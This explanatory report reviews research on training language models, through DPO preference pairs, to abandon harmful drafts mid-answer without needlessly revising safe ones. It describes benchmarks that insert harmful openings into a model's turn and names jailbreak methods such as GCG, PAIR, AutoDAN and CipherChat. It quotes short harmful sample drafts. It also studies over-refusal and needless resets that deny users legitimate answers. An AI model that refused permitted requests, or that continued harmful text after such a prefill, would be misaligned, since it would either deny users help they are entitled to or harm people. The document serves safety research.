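# Training language models with preference pairs to revise harmful answers and leave safe ones alone

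## What it means to revise a harmful answer, and to revise too often

A large language model writes its answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse requests for harmful material. For cases where refusal fails, researchers have since trained models to stop partway through a harmful answer and write something safe instead. They teach this with pairs of example responses, one better and one worse. If the training is careless, the model also breaks off harmless answers.

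In this report, a draft is whatever the model has written, complete or not, before any revision. A revision happens when the model itself abandons or corrects its draft within the same generation. This excludes cases where an outside filter blocks a finished answer or a user asks for another try. The trigger is the special token, tag or phrase that begins a revision. Over-reflection means starting to revise a safe draft. Over-refusal means declining a request that the model could have answered safely.

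### Why refusing at the start is not enough

Ordinary refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals, nearly all of which open with similar phrases, such as "I cannot", "I apologize" or "I am unable". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) argues that this training mostly changes the model's behaviour over those first few tokens. Even a model with no safety training will usually complete a refusal if somebody starts one for it, because it has learned from ordinary text that a passage beginning "I cannot fulfill" rarely goes on to comply. Training can therefore produce refusals just by making the opening words more probable.

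Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training mostly changes the beginning of a refusal. A model predicts each token from the request and the answer so far, so it tends to continue what is already written. Training changes a model very little where it already predicts the next token with confidence. Once a refusal has begun, the model predicts the rest with some confidence, so training on the later tokens has little effect. The proof assumes that the model is nearly certain of those later tokens, which is rarely true for real prose, and Lyu and colleagues claim only a weaker version of the result for actual models.

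The same tendency works against safety once an answer starts harmfully. This can happen because the model picks its words partly at random and an unusual one comes up, or because someone else has supplied the first words. An answer can also start well and turn harmful later. Once it has, the refusal training has little effect, and the model will most likely continue the harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues argue that neither of the two common stages of training gives a model much practice at recovering from a harmful opening. In the stage where the model imitates written examples, people don't naturally write half a harmful answer followed by a refusal. In the stage where the model receives scores for its own answers, it soon opens almost every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, so harmful openings are rarely produced or penalized. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM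 Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, add that current methods treat a whole response as either safe or unsafe, which leaves no place for one that starts badly and recovers. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) attributes this gap to the unrealistic assumption that a well-trained model will always refuse at once.

According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a strong internal signal of harm remains in the middle of a harmful answer, and inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn is enough to bring the refusal back. The model therefore seems to have the information it needs, but ordinary training does not teach it to use that information reliably to change course.

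Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, describe revision training as a way to recover from harmful answers, in contrast to preventing them. They hypothesize that a model can check existing text more easily than it can rule out every bad opening in advance. This is plausible because an unfamiliar language or an encoding can hide a request's purpose, but an answer useful to the person asking must still contain the harmful material. However, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Course-Correction*, rank an answer that was safe from the start above any corrected one, and an early correction above a late one.

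### One answer, revised in three ways

*Backtracking for Safety* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example. A user asks how a good leader operates. The model writes a sensible sentence about vision and communication, then adds "He is smart and confident", as if leaders were men. Because the fault is small, it is easier to see what each kind of revision does with the rest of the answer.

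In Zhang and colleagues' design, the model would produce a reset token that hides everything before it from the user, then rewrite the whole answer from the start. The user sees only the new answer, perhaps after a pause, and never learns that there was a draft.

Xu and colleagues study models that correct themselves in text the user can see. Here the user reads the sentence about "he", and the model continues with something like "However, a leader need not be a man". For serious cases, their trigger phrases include "However, I cannot provide". This method needs no special token and no software to hide text. Some models do this without being specifically trained to. Xu and colleagues began studying the behavior after noticing it in Llama2-Chat, an openly available model from Meta. The drawback is that the user has already read whatever came before the correction.

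Sel and colleagues' model edits only the faulty part of an answer. It outputs a marker for going back, copies the offending sentence word for word to identify what to remove, outputs a replacement marker, writes "They are smart and confident", and then continues the answer. The sentence about vision and communication stays unchanged.

For the leader question, the edit is plainly the best of these. Sel and colleagues give a starker example of pages of accurate code with one offensive comment, where discarding everything would be absurd. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) criticizes full resets for the same reason, but adds that copying out the faulty segment has a drawback too. When the request itself is malicious, though, a reset is enough, because the draft contains nothing worth saving and the right replacement is normally a refusal. Backtracking in view of the user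 looks weakest here, since the user may already have read a dangerous detail before the model retracts it.

### The four outcomes

A draft is either harmful or safe, and the model either revises it or does not.

| | The model revises | The model does not revise |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful draft | Harmful draft revised | Harmful draft missed |
| Safe draft | Safe draft needlessly revised (over-reflection) | Safe draft kept |

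Developers want a model to revise harmful drafts and leave safe ones alone. It could easily meet the first goal by revising every draft, or avoid over-reflecting (revising safe drafts) by never revising at all. Training only on harmful drafts pushes the model towards revising everything, because revision is always the right move in such data. The training pairs therefore have to teach it both when to revise and when to leave a draft alone.

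The table also leaves out how good the revised answer is. A model can revise a harmful draft into another harmful answer, or a safe draft into a slightly better one.

It is also not always obvious which row a draft belongs in. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a tutorial on creating and spreading fake news. The model writes that it may not be the best person for the job and suggests that the user give it a try, then resets and refuses. They count this as an unsafe draft correctly revised. This is debatable, because the draft contains no instructions and its only fault is a bit of encouragement. In another of their examples, the user requests a manifesto calling for violence and the draft is the single word "Sure". That word is harmless by itself and is a bad sign only when read with the request, so whoever labels drafts has to look at both.

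Whether a revision is appropriate also depends on the purpose of the deployment. Sel and colleagues mention a medical researcher who is studying what a model knows about medicine. A revision that correctly follows a general rule against medical information would hinder this user. Their design allows a separate trigger for each safety policy, so an operator can make one kind of revision rarer without affecting the others.

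### What a needless revision costs

According to Zhang and colleagues, resetting a draft that was already safe makes the user wait while the model writes text that nobody will read. Generating that text also takes up capacity on the operator's machines, leaving less for other users.

Unnecessary revision usually delays the start of an answer and adds useless text, but it can add the text without the delay. A model that revises where the user can see it shows its first word as promptly as ever, yet still pads the answer with a pointless change of direction. Both problems also depend on where the revision is triggered. A reset discards everything written so far, which could be one word or three pages. An edit wastes roughly the length of the segment that the model copies out and rewrites.

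The third problem is that a refusal can replace a good answer. This does not depend on the length of the draft, and it is more serious than delay or waste because a person with a legitimate question gets nothing. An operator might reasonably accept delay and waste in exchange for a safer model, but a lost answer is much harder to justify, particularly when the model had already begun to give it. *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (2024), which has models review their own responses, calls this overblocking and measures the share of safe responses that are kept after the review.

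### Why over-reflection is not over-refusal

Over-reflection and over-refusal are different faults, although a needless revision can end in a refusal. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the model declines to help with identity theft, which is a good response, then resets and declines again in different words. This is over-reflection, because the draft was safe, but not over-refusal, because no legitimate request went unanswered. The only damage was some delay and wasted text.

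Over-refusal can also occur without any revision. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for over-refusal, uses the common definition, in which a model declines although a safe and plausible answer exists. One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. *aiXamine* (2025), a service for testing models, gives the example "how to kill a Python process", where a programmer only wants to stop a running program. A model that answers this question with an apology in its first sentence has over-refused but not over-reflected, because it never started a revision.

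The model can mishandle the programmer's question in other ways too. If it begins to explain the right command, produces a trigger, and then refuses, it has both over-reflected and wrongly refused. If it produces the trigger and then explains the same command again, it has only over-reflected, and the programmer gets the answer a little late. A model that starts revising its visible answer halfway through a good explanation could also easily end up partially refusing, which *XSTest* (2023), a set of safe test prompts that sound dangerous, counts separately from a full refusal.

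Anyone evaluating a trained model therefore has to count triggers and refusals separately, because a model can refuse too often from the first word without triggering a revision, and it can keep rewriting good answers without refusing.

### How the training works, in plain words

The training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer takes a model already trained on a large body of text, shows it prompts with the responses it should give, and adjusts it to make those responses more probable. For revision, the examples include triggers, because the model might otherwise never produce one for later training to work on.

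A preference pair shows the model both what to write and what to avoid, whereas imitation shows it only what to write. Each pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". In pairs that reward revision, the chosen response starts harmfully and recovers, while the rejected one starts harmfully and carries on. In pairs that discourage over-reflection, the chosen response is an uninterrupted safe answer, while the rejected one breaks off for no reason. The trigger for revision therefore appears in the chosen responses of some pairs and the rejected responses of others. Making it more common or rarer everywhere would satisfy only half of the pairs, so the training pushes the model to make the trigger depend on the preceding draft.

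Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a way of learning from such pairs. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to score responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to remove the separate scorer and directly train the language model to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round have the most influence on training, and a pair's influence fades as the model learns to rank it correctly.

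DPO measures how much the probability of each response has changed relative to a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the language model, normally taken at the end of supervised fine-tuning. A long answer has a tiny probability simply because it is long, and comparing it with the reference model corrects for this. The comparison also discourages the model from drifting far from what it could already do.

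DPO has a weakness that matters for safety. Zhao and colleagues point out that it trains a model to widen the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected responses, and the gap can widen because the rejected response becomes less probable while the chosen one barely changes. Once the gap is wide enough, DPO stops pushing the two apart. This may not matter much for style, but a model trained to abandon harmful drafts has to actually produce the trigger for doing so when it is needed, and a slight increase in the trigger's probability is not enough.

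At this scale, responses are usually labelled as safe or unsafe by a separate model called a safety classifier. Zhang and colleagues use Llama Guard 2, also from Meta, to sort their training data and to find harmful prefixes. A harmful prefix is the opening of a harmful response, cut at a point where the harm is already recognisable. The classifier's mistakes end up in the preference pairs. For example, if it flags a safe opening as harmful, the resulting pair rewards the model for over-reflecting.

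Developers use the same kind of classifier to score the finished model, but it doesn't detect unnecessary refusals. If a model refuses to tell the programmer how to stop a running program, the classifier will correctly label the refusal safe because it contains nothing harmful. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) concludes that the way such a classifier is built makes it unsuitable for measuring over-refusal, and looks for the typical wording of refusals instead.

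## Building pairs that reward revising a harmful draft

Using preference pairs to teach revision goes back to two 2024 papers, *Course-Correction* (Xu et al., July) and *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang et al., September). The papers draw their drafts and safe text from different sources, which affects what a model can learn from the pairs.

### Turning a safe and an unsafe response into a pair

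Many developers already have the data to build these pairs. To make a safety dataset, they usually sample several answers to a prompt from a model and ask people to compare them, which often yields a safe response, y⁺, and an unsafe one, y⁻. The unsafe response isn't useful for supervised fine-tuning, because a model that imitates unsafe answers becomes less safe. Zhang and colleagues use the opening of y⁻ as the harmful draft.

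Zhang and colleagues took their responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human judgements on model answers. In this collection, the preferred answer is sometimes unsafe, and many of the prompts have nothing to do with safety. They therefore ran Llama Guard 2 over it and kept an entry only if the classifier rated the preferred answer safe and the other one unsafe. This removed about 90% of the data and left 1,367 entries.

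The next step is to find the harmful prefix. Zhang and colleagues cut y⁻ at a random point and have the classifier judge the text before the cut. If the classifier rates that text safe, they try another random cut, and they stop at the first prefix that it rates unsafe. The finished pair is:

- chosen: prefix(y⁻) + [RESET] + y⁺
- rejected: y⁻

Here the plus sign joins pieces of text and [RESET] is the reset token. Each chosen response has only one reset, because Zhang and colleagues assume that a model will reset at most once per answer. This assumption lets them use standard training algorithms unchanged.

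Marking a response as "chosen" when it opens with harmful text doesn't directly train the model to open that way, because DPO compares the two responses and the contribution of their shared opening cancels out. The pair directly affects only what comes after the opening, where the model either resets or carries on, so it doesn't directly make harmful openings rarer either.

### Where to cut the harmful response

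Zhang and colleagues want the model to reset as soon as its text becomes recognisably unsafe. If the harmful draft is cut off too late, the model learns to write a lot of wasted harmful text before it resets. A model trained on drafts cut off before they show any sign of harm would learn to reset after openings that also begin good answers.

The sampling avoids early cuts better than late ones. The classifier rejects prefixes that look harmless, but it accepts any prefix long enough to look harmful, including nearly the whole response. Suppose y⁻ is 100 tokens long, the harm is recognisable from token 20, and every cut is equally likely. The accepted cut then falls between tokens 20 and 100, on average at about token 60, which is about 40 tokens later than necessary. A developer could get closer to the stated aim by testing every length and keeping the shortest flagged prefix. That would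 take more classifier calls and make each false alarm more damaging, because one wrong flag near the start could set the cut.

### A worked example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a user who writes, "I need to bring cocaine to work. Where should I hide it?" The safe response is "I cannot help you smuggle drugs into a workplace," and the unsafe one is "Maybe try hiding cocaine in your water bottle."

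Suppose the first random cut leaves "Maybe try". The classifier would probably rate this safe, since almost any suggestion could follow, so the procedure draws again. The next cut leaves "Maybe try hiding", which the classifier flags. The finished pair is:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Chosen | Maybe try hiding [RESET] I cannot help you smuggle drugs into a workplace. |
| Rejected | Maybe try hiding cocaine in your water bottle. |

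The flagged prefix does not mention cocaine and is harmful only because of the prompt. A developer who gives the classifier the prefix without the prompt would therefore cut responses later, and would not cut some of them.

The safe response never refers to the draft, so it also fits wherever the draft is cut off. Nobody has to write or generate new text to build the pairs.

### C2-Syn: six ranked responses to each request

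Xu and colleagues generated most of the text in their training set, C2-Syn, starting from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of questions and model answers with safety labels. They kept entries with "How" or "What" in the question and at least one unsafe answer longer than 80 tokens. Of the 58,435 entries that passed, they used 50,000 for training and drew 500 of the rest for testing.

For each request, they prepare six responses. One is the full harmful answer from the dataset. Another is a safe answer, which they get by simply putting the request to Llama2-Chat 7B (the 7B means seven billion parameters). The other four begin harmfully and then turn back at different points:

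1. They list the punctuation marks in the harmful answer and cut it at the marks roughly one, two, three and four fifths of the way through the list. Cutting at punctuation avoids breaking off in the middle of a phrase.
2. After each cut they add a trigger, picked at random from 16 phrases such as "But I must point out that". The variety is there to stop the model from latching on to one fixed phrase.
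3. Llama2-Chat continues from the trigger, and usually explains why it will not help.

They then rank the six responses, with the safe answer first, the four corrected answers next, from the earliest correction to the latest, and the uncorrected harmful answer last. No person or model has to judge individual responses, because the order follows from how the responses were made. Six responses give 15 possible pairs per request, so 50,000 requests give 750,000 pairs.

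Counting the pairs by type shows what the training emphasises:

| Chosen | Rejected | Pairs per request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe from the start | Any of the other five | 5 | 250,000 |
| Earlier correction | Later correction | 6 | 300,000 |
| Any correction | Harmful throughout | 4 | 200,000 |

Only the last row matches Zhang and colleagues' pair. The first row, which makes up a third of the data, is for prevention and trains the model not to begin a harmful answer.

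The ranking in the middle row may have a side effect. The latest of the four corrections beats only the uncorrected answer and loses to everything else, so it is rejected in four pairs and chosen in one. Training could push the model away from the harmful text before the late correction, as intended, but it could also make the late correction less likely. We cannot tell from the ranking alone which effect is stronger.

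Three annotators, all co-authors of the paper, read 200 of the corrected responses and judged by majority vote that 98% did turn back from the harmful answer. One that failed answered a request about having an abortion without the father's knowledge. After the trigger "but I must emphasize that", Llama2-Chat went on to recommend a medical professional "to get the best results". A weakness of using ordinary phrases as triggers is that several of the 16 can introduce more help as easily as a refusal.

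### C2-Eval: testing whether a model turns back

Xu and colleagues' benchmark, C2-Eval, uses the 500 held-out requests. They give the model a request and insert the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer as though the model had written them. The model then writes up to 32 more tokens, and they repeat this 20 times with random sampling. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, judges whether each continuation turns away from the harmful answer. The score Corr@*k* is the percentage that do, averaged over the requests, and the overall score is the mean of Corr@*k* for *k* = 10, 20, ..., 80. The test works only on openly available models, because many commercial services don't let outsiders insert text into the model's turn.

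The ten models differed enormously:

| Model | Corr@10 (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Instruct 8B | 96.35 | 96.31 |
| Phi-3 Small 7B | 95.40 | 89.15 |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.40 | 85.47 |
| Llama2-Chat 7B | 66.60 | 61.63 |
| ChatGLM4 9B | 55.55 | 38.91 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 31.00 | 21.40 |
| Qwen2 72B | 17.40 | 18.15 |
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 15.95 | 15.14 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 12.60 | 13.02 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 21.00 | 10.26 |

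Size does not explain the differences. Qwen2 72B is about ten times as large as Qwen2 7B and did far worse. Vicuna, the only one of the ten models without specific safety training, was near the bottom, but so were three Qwen2 models that had received it.

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 100 samples and found that it reported a correction in about 15% of the cases where there was none. At that rate, a model that never corrected itself would still score about 15%, so the four lowest-scoring models may hardly correct themselves at all. GPT-4o also missed about 15% of real corrections. If it did so for every model, even a perfect one would score just under 85%, but three models scored higher than that, so the error rate must vary between models.

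A more serious problem is that the score counts corrections that come too late to help. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the model finishes explaining how to siphon petrol from somebody's car and then adds that stealing is illegal. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to count only corrections made before the harmful answer was complete. After 10 inserted tokens, Llama2-Chat corrected itself in 65.6% of cases and did so in time in 52.4%. After 80 tokens, it corrected itself in 71.4% of cases but in time in only 3.2%. Its high ordinary score on long harmful drafts therefore comes mostly from warnings added at the end.

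The shortest drafts are barely harmful. Ten tokens are about enough for "Of course, I can help you with that", so Corr@10 mostly measures whether a model can still refuse after agreeing to help.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is also biased because the inserted text comes from Llama models and is less natural for other models to continue. They suggest using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety training) to collect harmful answers from each model before testing it, but they didn't do this because they wanted to keep the benchmark ready to use.

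### What training on C2-Syn achieved

Xu and colleagues trained Llama2-Chat 7B and Qwen2 7B with DPO for three passes over the pairs. Besides C2-Eval, they tested the models against four jailbreak methods and measured the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that end in a harmful final response. GCG adds an optimised string of near-gibberish to the request. PAIR uses another language model to reword the request repeatedly, AutoDAN evolves long role-play prompts, and CipherChat writes the request in cipher.

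| Measure (%) | Llama2-Chat 7B, before → after | Qwen2 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Corr@10 | 66.60 → 90.85 | 85.40 → 89.42 |
| Mean C2-Eval score | 61.63 → 83.49 | 85.47 → 86.90 |
| GCG success | 70.95 → 38.57 | 66.67 → 46.00 |
| PAIR success | 10 → 8 | 26 → 25 |
| AutoDAN success | 54 → 52 | 98 → 97 |
| CipherChat success | 75 → 50 | 50 → 25 |

Llama2-Chat improved a great deal on C2-Eval. Its average gain over all draft lengths was nearly as large as its gain on the shortest drafts, so the pairs that rank late corrections low don't seem to have stopped it from correcting itself within the first 80 tokens. In a smaller check on 20 harmful prompts, Xu and colleagues found that words such as "sorry" and "cannot" had become more probable immediately after a harmful draft, especially one longer than 30 tokens. Qwen2 had less room to improve and gained little. The test requests come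 from the same filtered pool as the training data, so these results are weaker evidence of how the models would handle unfamiliar kinds of request.

The GCG jailbreak became much less effective against both models, but PAIR and AutoDAN were about as effective as before, and AutoDAN still worked on Qwen2 almost every time. The CipherChat figures are all multiples of 25, as they would be in a test with very few prompts, so the drops in them may not mean much.

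It is also unclear how much of the improvement against GCG comes from revision. A third of the pairs train the model to be safe from the start, and in the sample answers that Xu and colleagues print for GCG and PAIR, the trained model refuses in its first sentence, so it has no harmful draft to correct. C2-Eval is better evidence about revision because every test begins with harmful text already in place. Separating the two effects on jailbreaks would require training a second model without the 250,000 pairs whose preferred answer is safe from the start.

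Xu and colleagues report that general performance fell by less than 1%, which is true of most of their benchmarks but not all. Llama2-Chat lost 1.14 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Qwen2 dropped from 8.41 to 7.95 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which scores conversations. But Llama2-Chat's MT-Bench score rose from 6.27 to 6.93, so there was no consistent decline.

### How the two designs compare

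The timing of a correction matters much more in Xu and colleagues' design, where the user can read the draft, than in Zhang and colleagues', where a reset hides it. This is why 300,000 of the pairs in C2-Syn serve only to favour an earlier correction over a later one. Zhang and colleagues have no such pairs.

The safe text also comes from different sources. Zhang and colleagues reuse an answer that somebody preferred with no bad draft in view. This suits a reset, after which the user should see a complete answer that makes sense by itself. A visible correction has to follow on from the draft, so Xu and colleagues use Llama2-Chat to write each one, for a total of 250,000 generated responses, including the safe answers. Qwen2 therefore learns to correct itself in another model's words, although its results suggest that this doesn't do much harm.

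A wrong safety label can damage Zhang and colleagues' pairs. If the classifier misses a harmful prefix, the procedure draws another, and the cut may come later. If it flags a harmless prefix, the pair rewards the model for resetting too early. The worst mistake is to rate a good answer as unsafe during the initial filtering, because the pair then trains the model to abandon that answer for another.

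False alarms make up a larger share of the accepted cuts when the harm comes late in a response. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless prefixes and correctly flags 90% of harmful ones. If the harm becomes recognisable halfway through, about 5% of the accepted cuts will be false alarms. If it becomes recognisable only in the last tenth, most random cuts land in harmless text, and the share rises to a third. A developer whose data includes long answers that turn harmful near the end should check a sample of the cuts by hand.

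Xu and colleagues place their cuts without a classifier. They rely on the dataset's label for the whole answer and assume that any opening of an unsafe answer is a harmful draft. If the label is wrong, all 15 pairs for that request are affected, and four of them reward the model for breaking off a safe answer instead of finishing it. Even when the label is right, the answer may not yet be harmful at the first cut.

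One of the paper's sample responses corrects a draft that contains nothing dangerous. The user asks how to live in someone's house without them knowing. The draft recommends having "a legitimate reason for being there" and begins to mention a relative who lives in the house. Then the trigger appears, followed by a lecture about trespassing. C2-Syn still ranks this response above the completed answer. The human check would not have caught the mistake, because annotators judged whether the correction worked, not whether the draft was harmful.

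### What later work changed

Later researchers have mostly tried to locate the harm more precisely. Sel and colleagues split each faulty passage into a harmless lead-in and the harmful part that follows, so that their data records where the harm starts. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* instead inserts violations into safe text. The developer then knows exactly which words are at fault, although an inserted violation may not look much like one that a model would produce by itself.

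Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, object to fixed prefixes, arguing that prefixes from a static dataset cover only a small part of what can go wrong and that a model's typical mistakes change during training. Their method instead collects harmful openings from the reasoning of the model being trained and uses them for reinforcement learning. A classifier labels each token, and the text counts as harmful only if two consecutive tokens are flagged, which guards against stray errors. The method then cuts the text at the earliest flagged token. As written, this rule could still cut the text at a stray early flag if the text turns harmful later.

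### C2-Syn has no pair that protects a safe draft

Zhang and colleagues add pairs that discourage needless resets, but C2-Syn has no pairs designed to penalise turning back from a safe draft. Every draft in it comes from an answer labelled unsafe. The one response that is safe throughout is always chosen, and the responses it is paired with all begin with text from that unsafe answer. No pair therefore shows a good answer preferred over the same answer with a needless interruption.

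Some drafts are harmless by accident, as with the question about living in someone's house, but these make matters worse. If the draft before the earliest correction is harmless, the response that abandons that draft is still preferred in four of its five pairs, over the three later corrections and the uncorrected answer. It loses only to the answer that was safe from the start. For a harmful request, that answer will usually be a refusal, so the pair teaches the model to refuse sooner, not to continue a harmless draft.

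Xu and colleagues intended all 50,000 requests to be harmful, but a question that contains "How" or "What" can easily be innocent, even if the dataset's answer to it was unsafe. If Llama2-Chat refuses an innocent question, C2-Syn ranks the refusal first.

Their tests would probably miss a model that had learned to interrupt itself too often. C2-Eval always starts from an answer labelled unsafe, so a model that reversed course on every answer would get a perfect score. Scores on the general benchmarks changed little, so it is unlikely that the model breaks off most of its answers. But those benchmarks would not detect a model that does so mainly when a safe question sounds dangerous, which is where a lack of counterexamples is most likely to matter.

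## Building pairs that penalise revising a safe draft

Zhang and colleagues protect safe drafts, as C2-Syn does not, with a second kind of pair in which resetting is the mistake. They cut the safe response y⁺ at a random point and build:

- chosen: y⁺
- rejected: prefix(y⁺) + [RESET] + y⁻

This counter-pair uses the same two responses as the pair that rewards a reset. It does not need a classifier to find the cut, because almost any opening of a safe response is itself safe. For the request about bringing cocaine to work, it could look like this:

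| | Text |
|---|---|
| Chosen | I cannot help you smuggle drugs into a workplace. |
| Rejected | I cannot help [RESET] Maybe try hiding cocaine in your water bottle. |

### The rejected response has two faults

The rejected response breaks off a good refusal with a needless reset, then gives harmful advice. Either fault alone would make it worse than the chosen response. A DPO preference pair indicates only which response is better, not why, so the model can learn to avoid the harmful advice without learning to avoid the reset.

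The mathematics of DPO shows how. Call the opening of the safe response p and the rest of it r. Let Δ stand for the change in a text's log probability since training began, measured against the reference model. The shared opening cancels out, and the gap that DPO tries to widen is:

Δ(r after p) − Δ([RESET] after p) − Δ(y⁻ after p + [RESET])

The model can widen this gap by making the rest of the safe answer more probable, or by making either the reset or the unsafe text after it less probable. DPO's loss depends only on their combined effect. The reset is a single token, while the unsafe text may have a hundred, so a small drop in the probability of each one adds up to a large change. Training does make the reset less probable at first, but this effect weakens as the gap widens, whatever has widened it. The next section shows this with numbers.

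The unsafe ending trains the model to write something safe after a reset, but the models hardly need this training. Zhang and colleagues observe that what their models write after a reset is almost always safe. In practice, a needless reset looks like the identity theft example, where the model replaced one refusal with another. The counter-pair instead penalises replacing a safe draft with an unsafe answer, which is a much rarer mistake.

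This problem also arises outside resets. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that two responses can differ in many ways unrelated to why one is preferred, which makes it hard for a model to learn the difference that matters. It addresses this by making the responses in a pair as alike as possible. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of language models, gives an example. Its developers took many chosen responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model. The large model's responses were also longer, and models trained on such pairs often learned to write longer responses as well as better ones.

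The trained models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments reset too often. On 1,033 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, Google's Gemma-2-2B reset in 60.6% of its answers and Meta's Llama-3-8B in 49.9%. When trained on the same data without resets, the same models gave unsafe answers to only 10.8% and 5.2% of the prompts. Many of the resets therefore probably interrupted drafts that would have ended safely, although a model that can reset may also start more of its answers badly. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that some resets were false positives.

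One would expect this if the counter-pairs mostly taught the models to avoid the unsafe ending. It is not proof, because Zhang and colleagues did not report training a model with a different counter-pair, or with none. There may also have been too few counter-pairs, or the classifier may have flagged too many harmless prefixes when the researchers built the other pairs.

### Three ways to isolate the reset

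Zhang and colleagues mentioned an alternative that ends with a second safe response, y′⁺, but left it untested for simplicity. A developer could also repeat the original safe response after the reset, or end the rejected response at the reset itself. The comparison below is based on how the pairs are built, not on published results.

| Rejected response | How it differs from the chosen one | What the model could learn instead of avoiding the reset |
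|---|---|---|
| prefix(y⁺) + [RESET] + y⁻ | A reset and an unsafe ending | To write safe text after a reset |
| prefix(y⁺) + [RESET] + y′⁺ | A reset and different safe wording | To avoid the style or faults of the second response |
| prefix(y⁺) + [RESET] + y⁺ | A reset and some repeated text | Not to repeat its draft after a reset |
| prefix(y⁺) + [RESET], with the chosen response cut one token after the prefix | A reset | Very little |

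When a second safe response, y′⁺, is used, the model can no longer rank the pair correctly by preferring safe text. The two responses still have to be about equally good. If y′⁺ is worse, the model can learn to avoid whatever makes it worse rather than the unnecessary reset. If y′⁺ is better, the pair trains the model to prefer the poorer answer, which is reasonable if the aim is to avoid delay but not if the reset fixed a real mistake.

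The second response should also come from the same source as the first. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared pairs whose chosen and rejected responses always came from the same two models with pairs drawn from a pool of models and ranked by a judge. The prompts and the difference in quality were meant to be the same in both settings, but the share of pairs that the trained model ranked correctly differed by about 27%. The paper attributes this to the model learning patterns specific to the two generators. If a developer takes every y⁺ from human-ranked data and every y′⁺ from a newer model, DPO could teach the model to tell the two sources apart but teach it little about the reset.

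Repeating y⁺ avoids this, because the user ends up with the same answer either way. In the cocaine example, the rejected response would be "I cannot help [RESET] I cannot help you smuggle drugs into a workplace." The reset only delays the answer, which is the fault the pair is meant to penalise. However, DPO also makes y⁺ less probable after the reset. The pair that rewards a reset makes the same y⁺ more probable after a reset from a harmful draft. If a developer builds both pairs for every prompt, these two effects should partly cancel out, leaving the draft as the main difference between a good reset and a bad one.

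If the rejected response ends at the reset token, there is no need to choose what text follows it. The chosen response would be "I cannot help you" and the rejected one "I cannot help [RESET]". Both must omit the token that marks the end of an answer, or the model will also learn something about when to stop. These pairs cannot teach the model to write a good answer after a reset, so they have to be used with pairs that do.

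*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same pair for mathematics. It trains a model to finish an answer and then either stop or produce a "refine" token and try again. The method samples answers from the model itself and checks them against the known solution. After a correct answer, the chosen response ends with the stop token and the rejected one with the refine token, so the two differ by one token. After a wrong answer, the preference is reversed. In a second stage, the correct solution follows the refine token in the pairs for wrong answers, while the pairs for correct answers stay the same.

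On GSM8K, a model with one billion parameters got 28.1% of the problems right with this method and 22.1% with supervised fine-tuning alone. Accuracy does not show how often the model revised needlessly, because a correct answer revised into another correct answer still counts as correct. Lee and colleagues suggest applying the method to safety but did not do so. It would need adapting, because their model decides whether to revise only at the end of an answer, when a harmful answer would already be complete.

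Reinforcement learning can penalise an unnecessary revision directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, such a revision scores −0.5 whatever text follows it, while a safe answer with no revision scores +1.

### One cut protects only one point in the answer

Each counter-pair penalises a reset at one position, but the model could reset at any token. If the chance of a reset at each token is 0.1%, the model would still interrupt about 18% of safe answers that are 200 tokens long. The chance has to be tiny at every position, which is hard to achieve with a single cut per answer.

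Random cuts help because they fall at different points in different answers. A developer could also make several counter-pairs from one safe answer, with cuts near the beginning, middle and end. This matters most for long answers, which can turn harmful at more points. Very early cuts are less useful because a draft consisting of "I" or "The" gives almost no evidence of whether the answer will be safe, so the model learns little from it about recognising a good draft.

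### Which safe drafts to use

Zhang and colleagues' counter-pair ends with an unsafe response, y⁻, so their filter keeps only prompts that have one. Most of these prompts are probably harmful requests. A request like "how to kill a Python process" has no obvious unsafe answer, so it would rarely pass the filter. The three variants above don't need y⁻ and can use any prompt with a good answer, which gives the developer a wider choice of safe drafts.

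**Safe refusals of harmful requests** let the developer change the draft while keeping the request the same. If the request is about cocaine, the model should carry on after "I cannot help" but reset after "Maybe try hiding". A model that reset whenever the request mentioned cocaine would get the refusal pair wrong. Refusals are therefore the best material for teaching the model to judge the draft and not just the request.

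If the only safe drafts in the data are refusals, training protects only the answers where a needless reset does the least damage. Some refusals also turn harmful partway through, for example by declining and then offering the same information as fiction. The data should include drafts like these, paired so that the model learns to reset them. Otherwise it may learn that any answer that starts with a polite refusal is safe.

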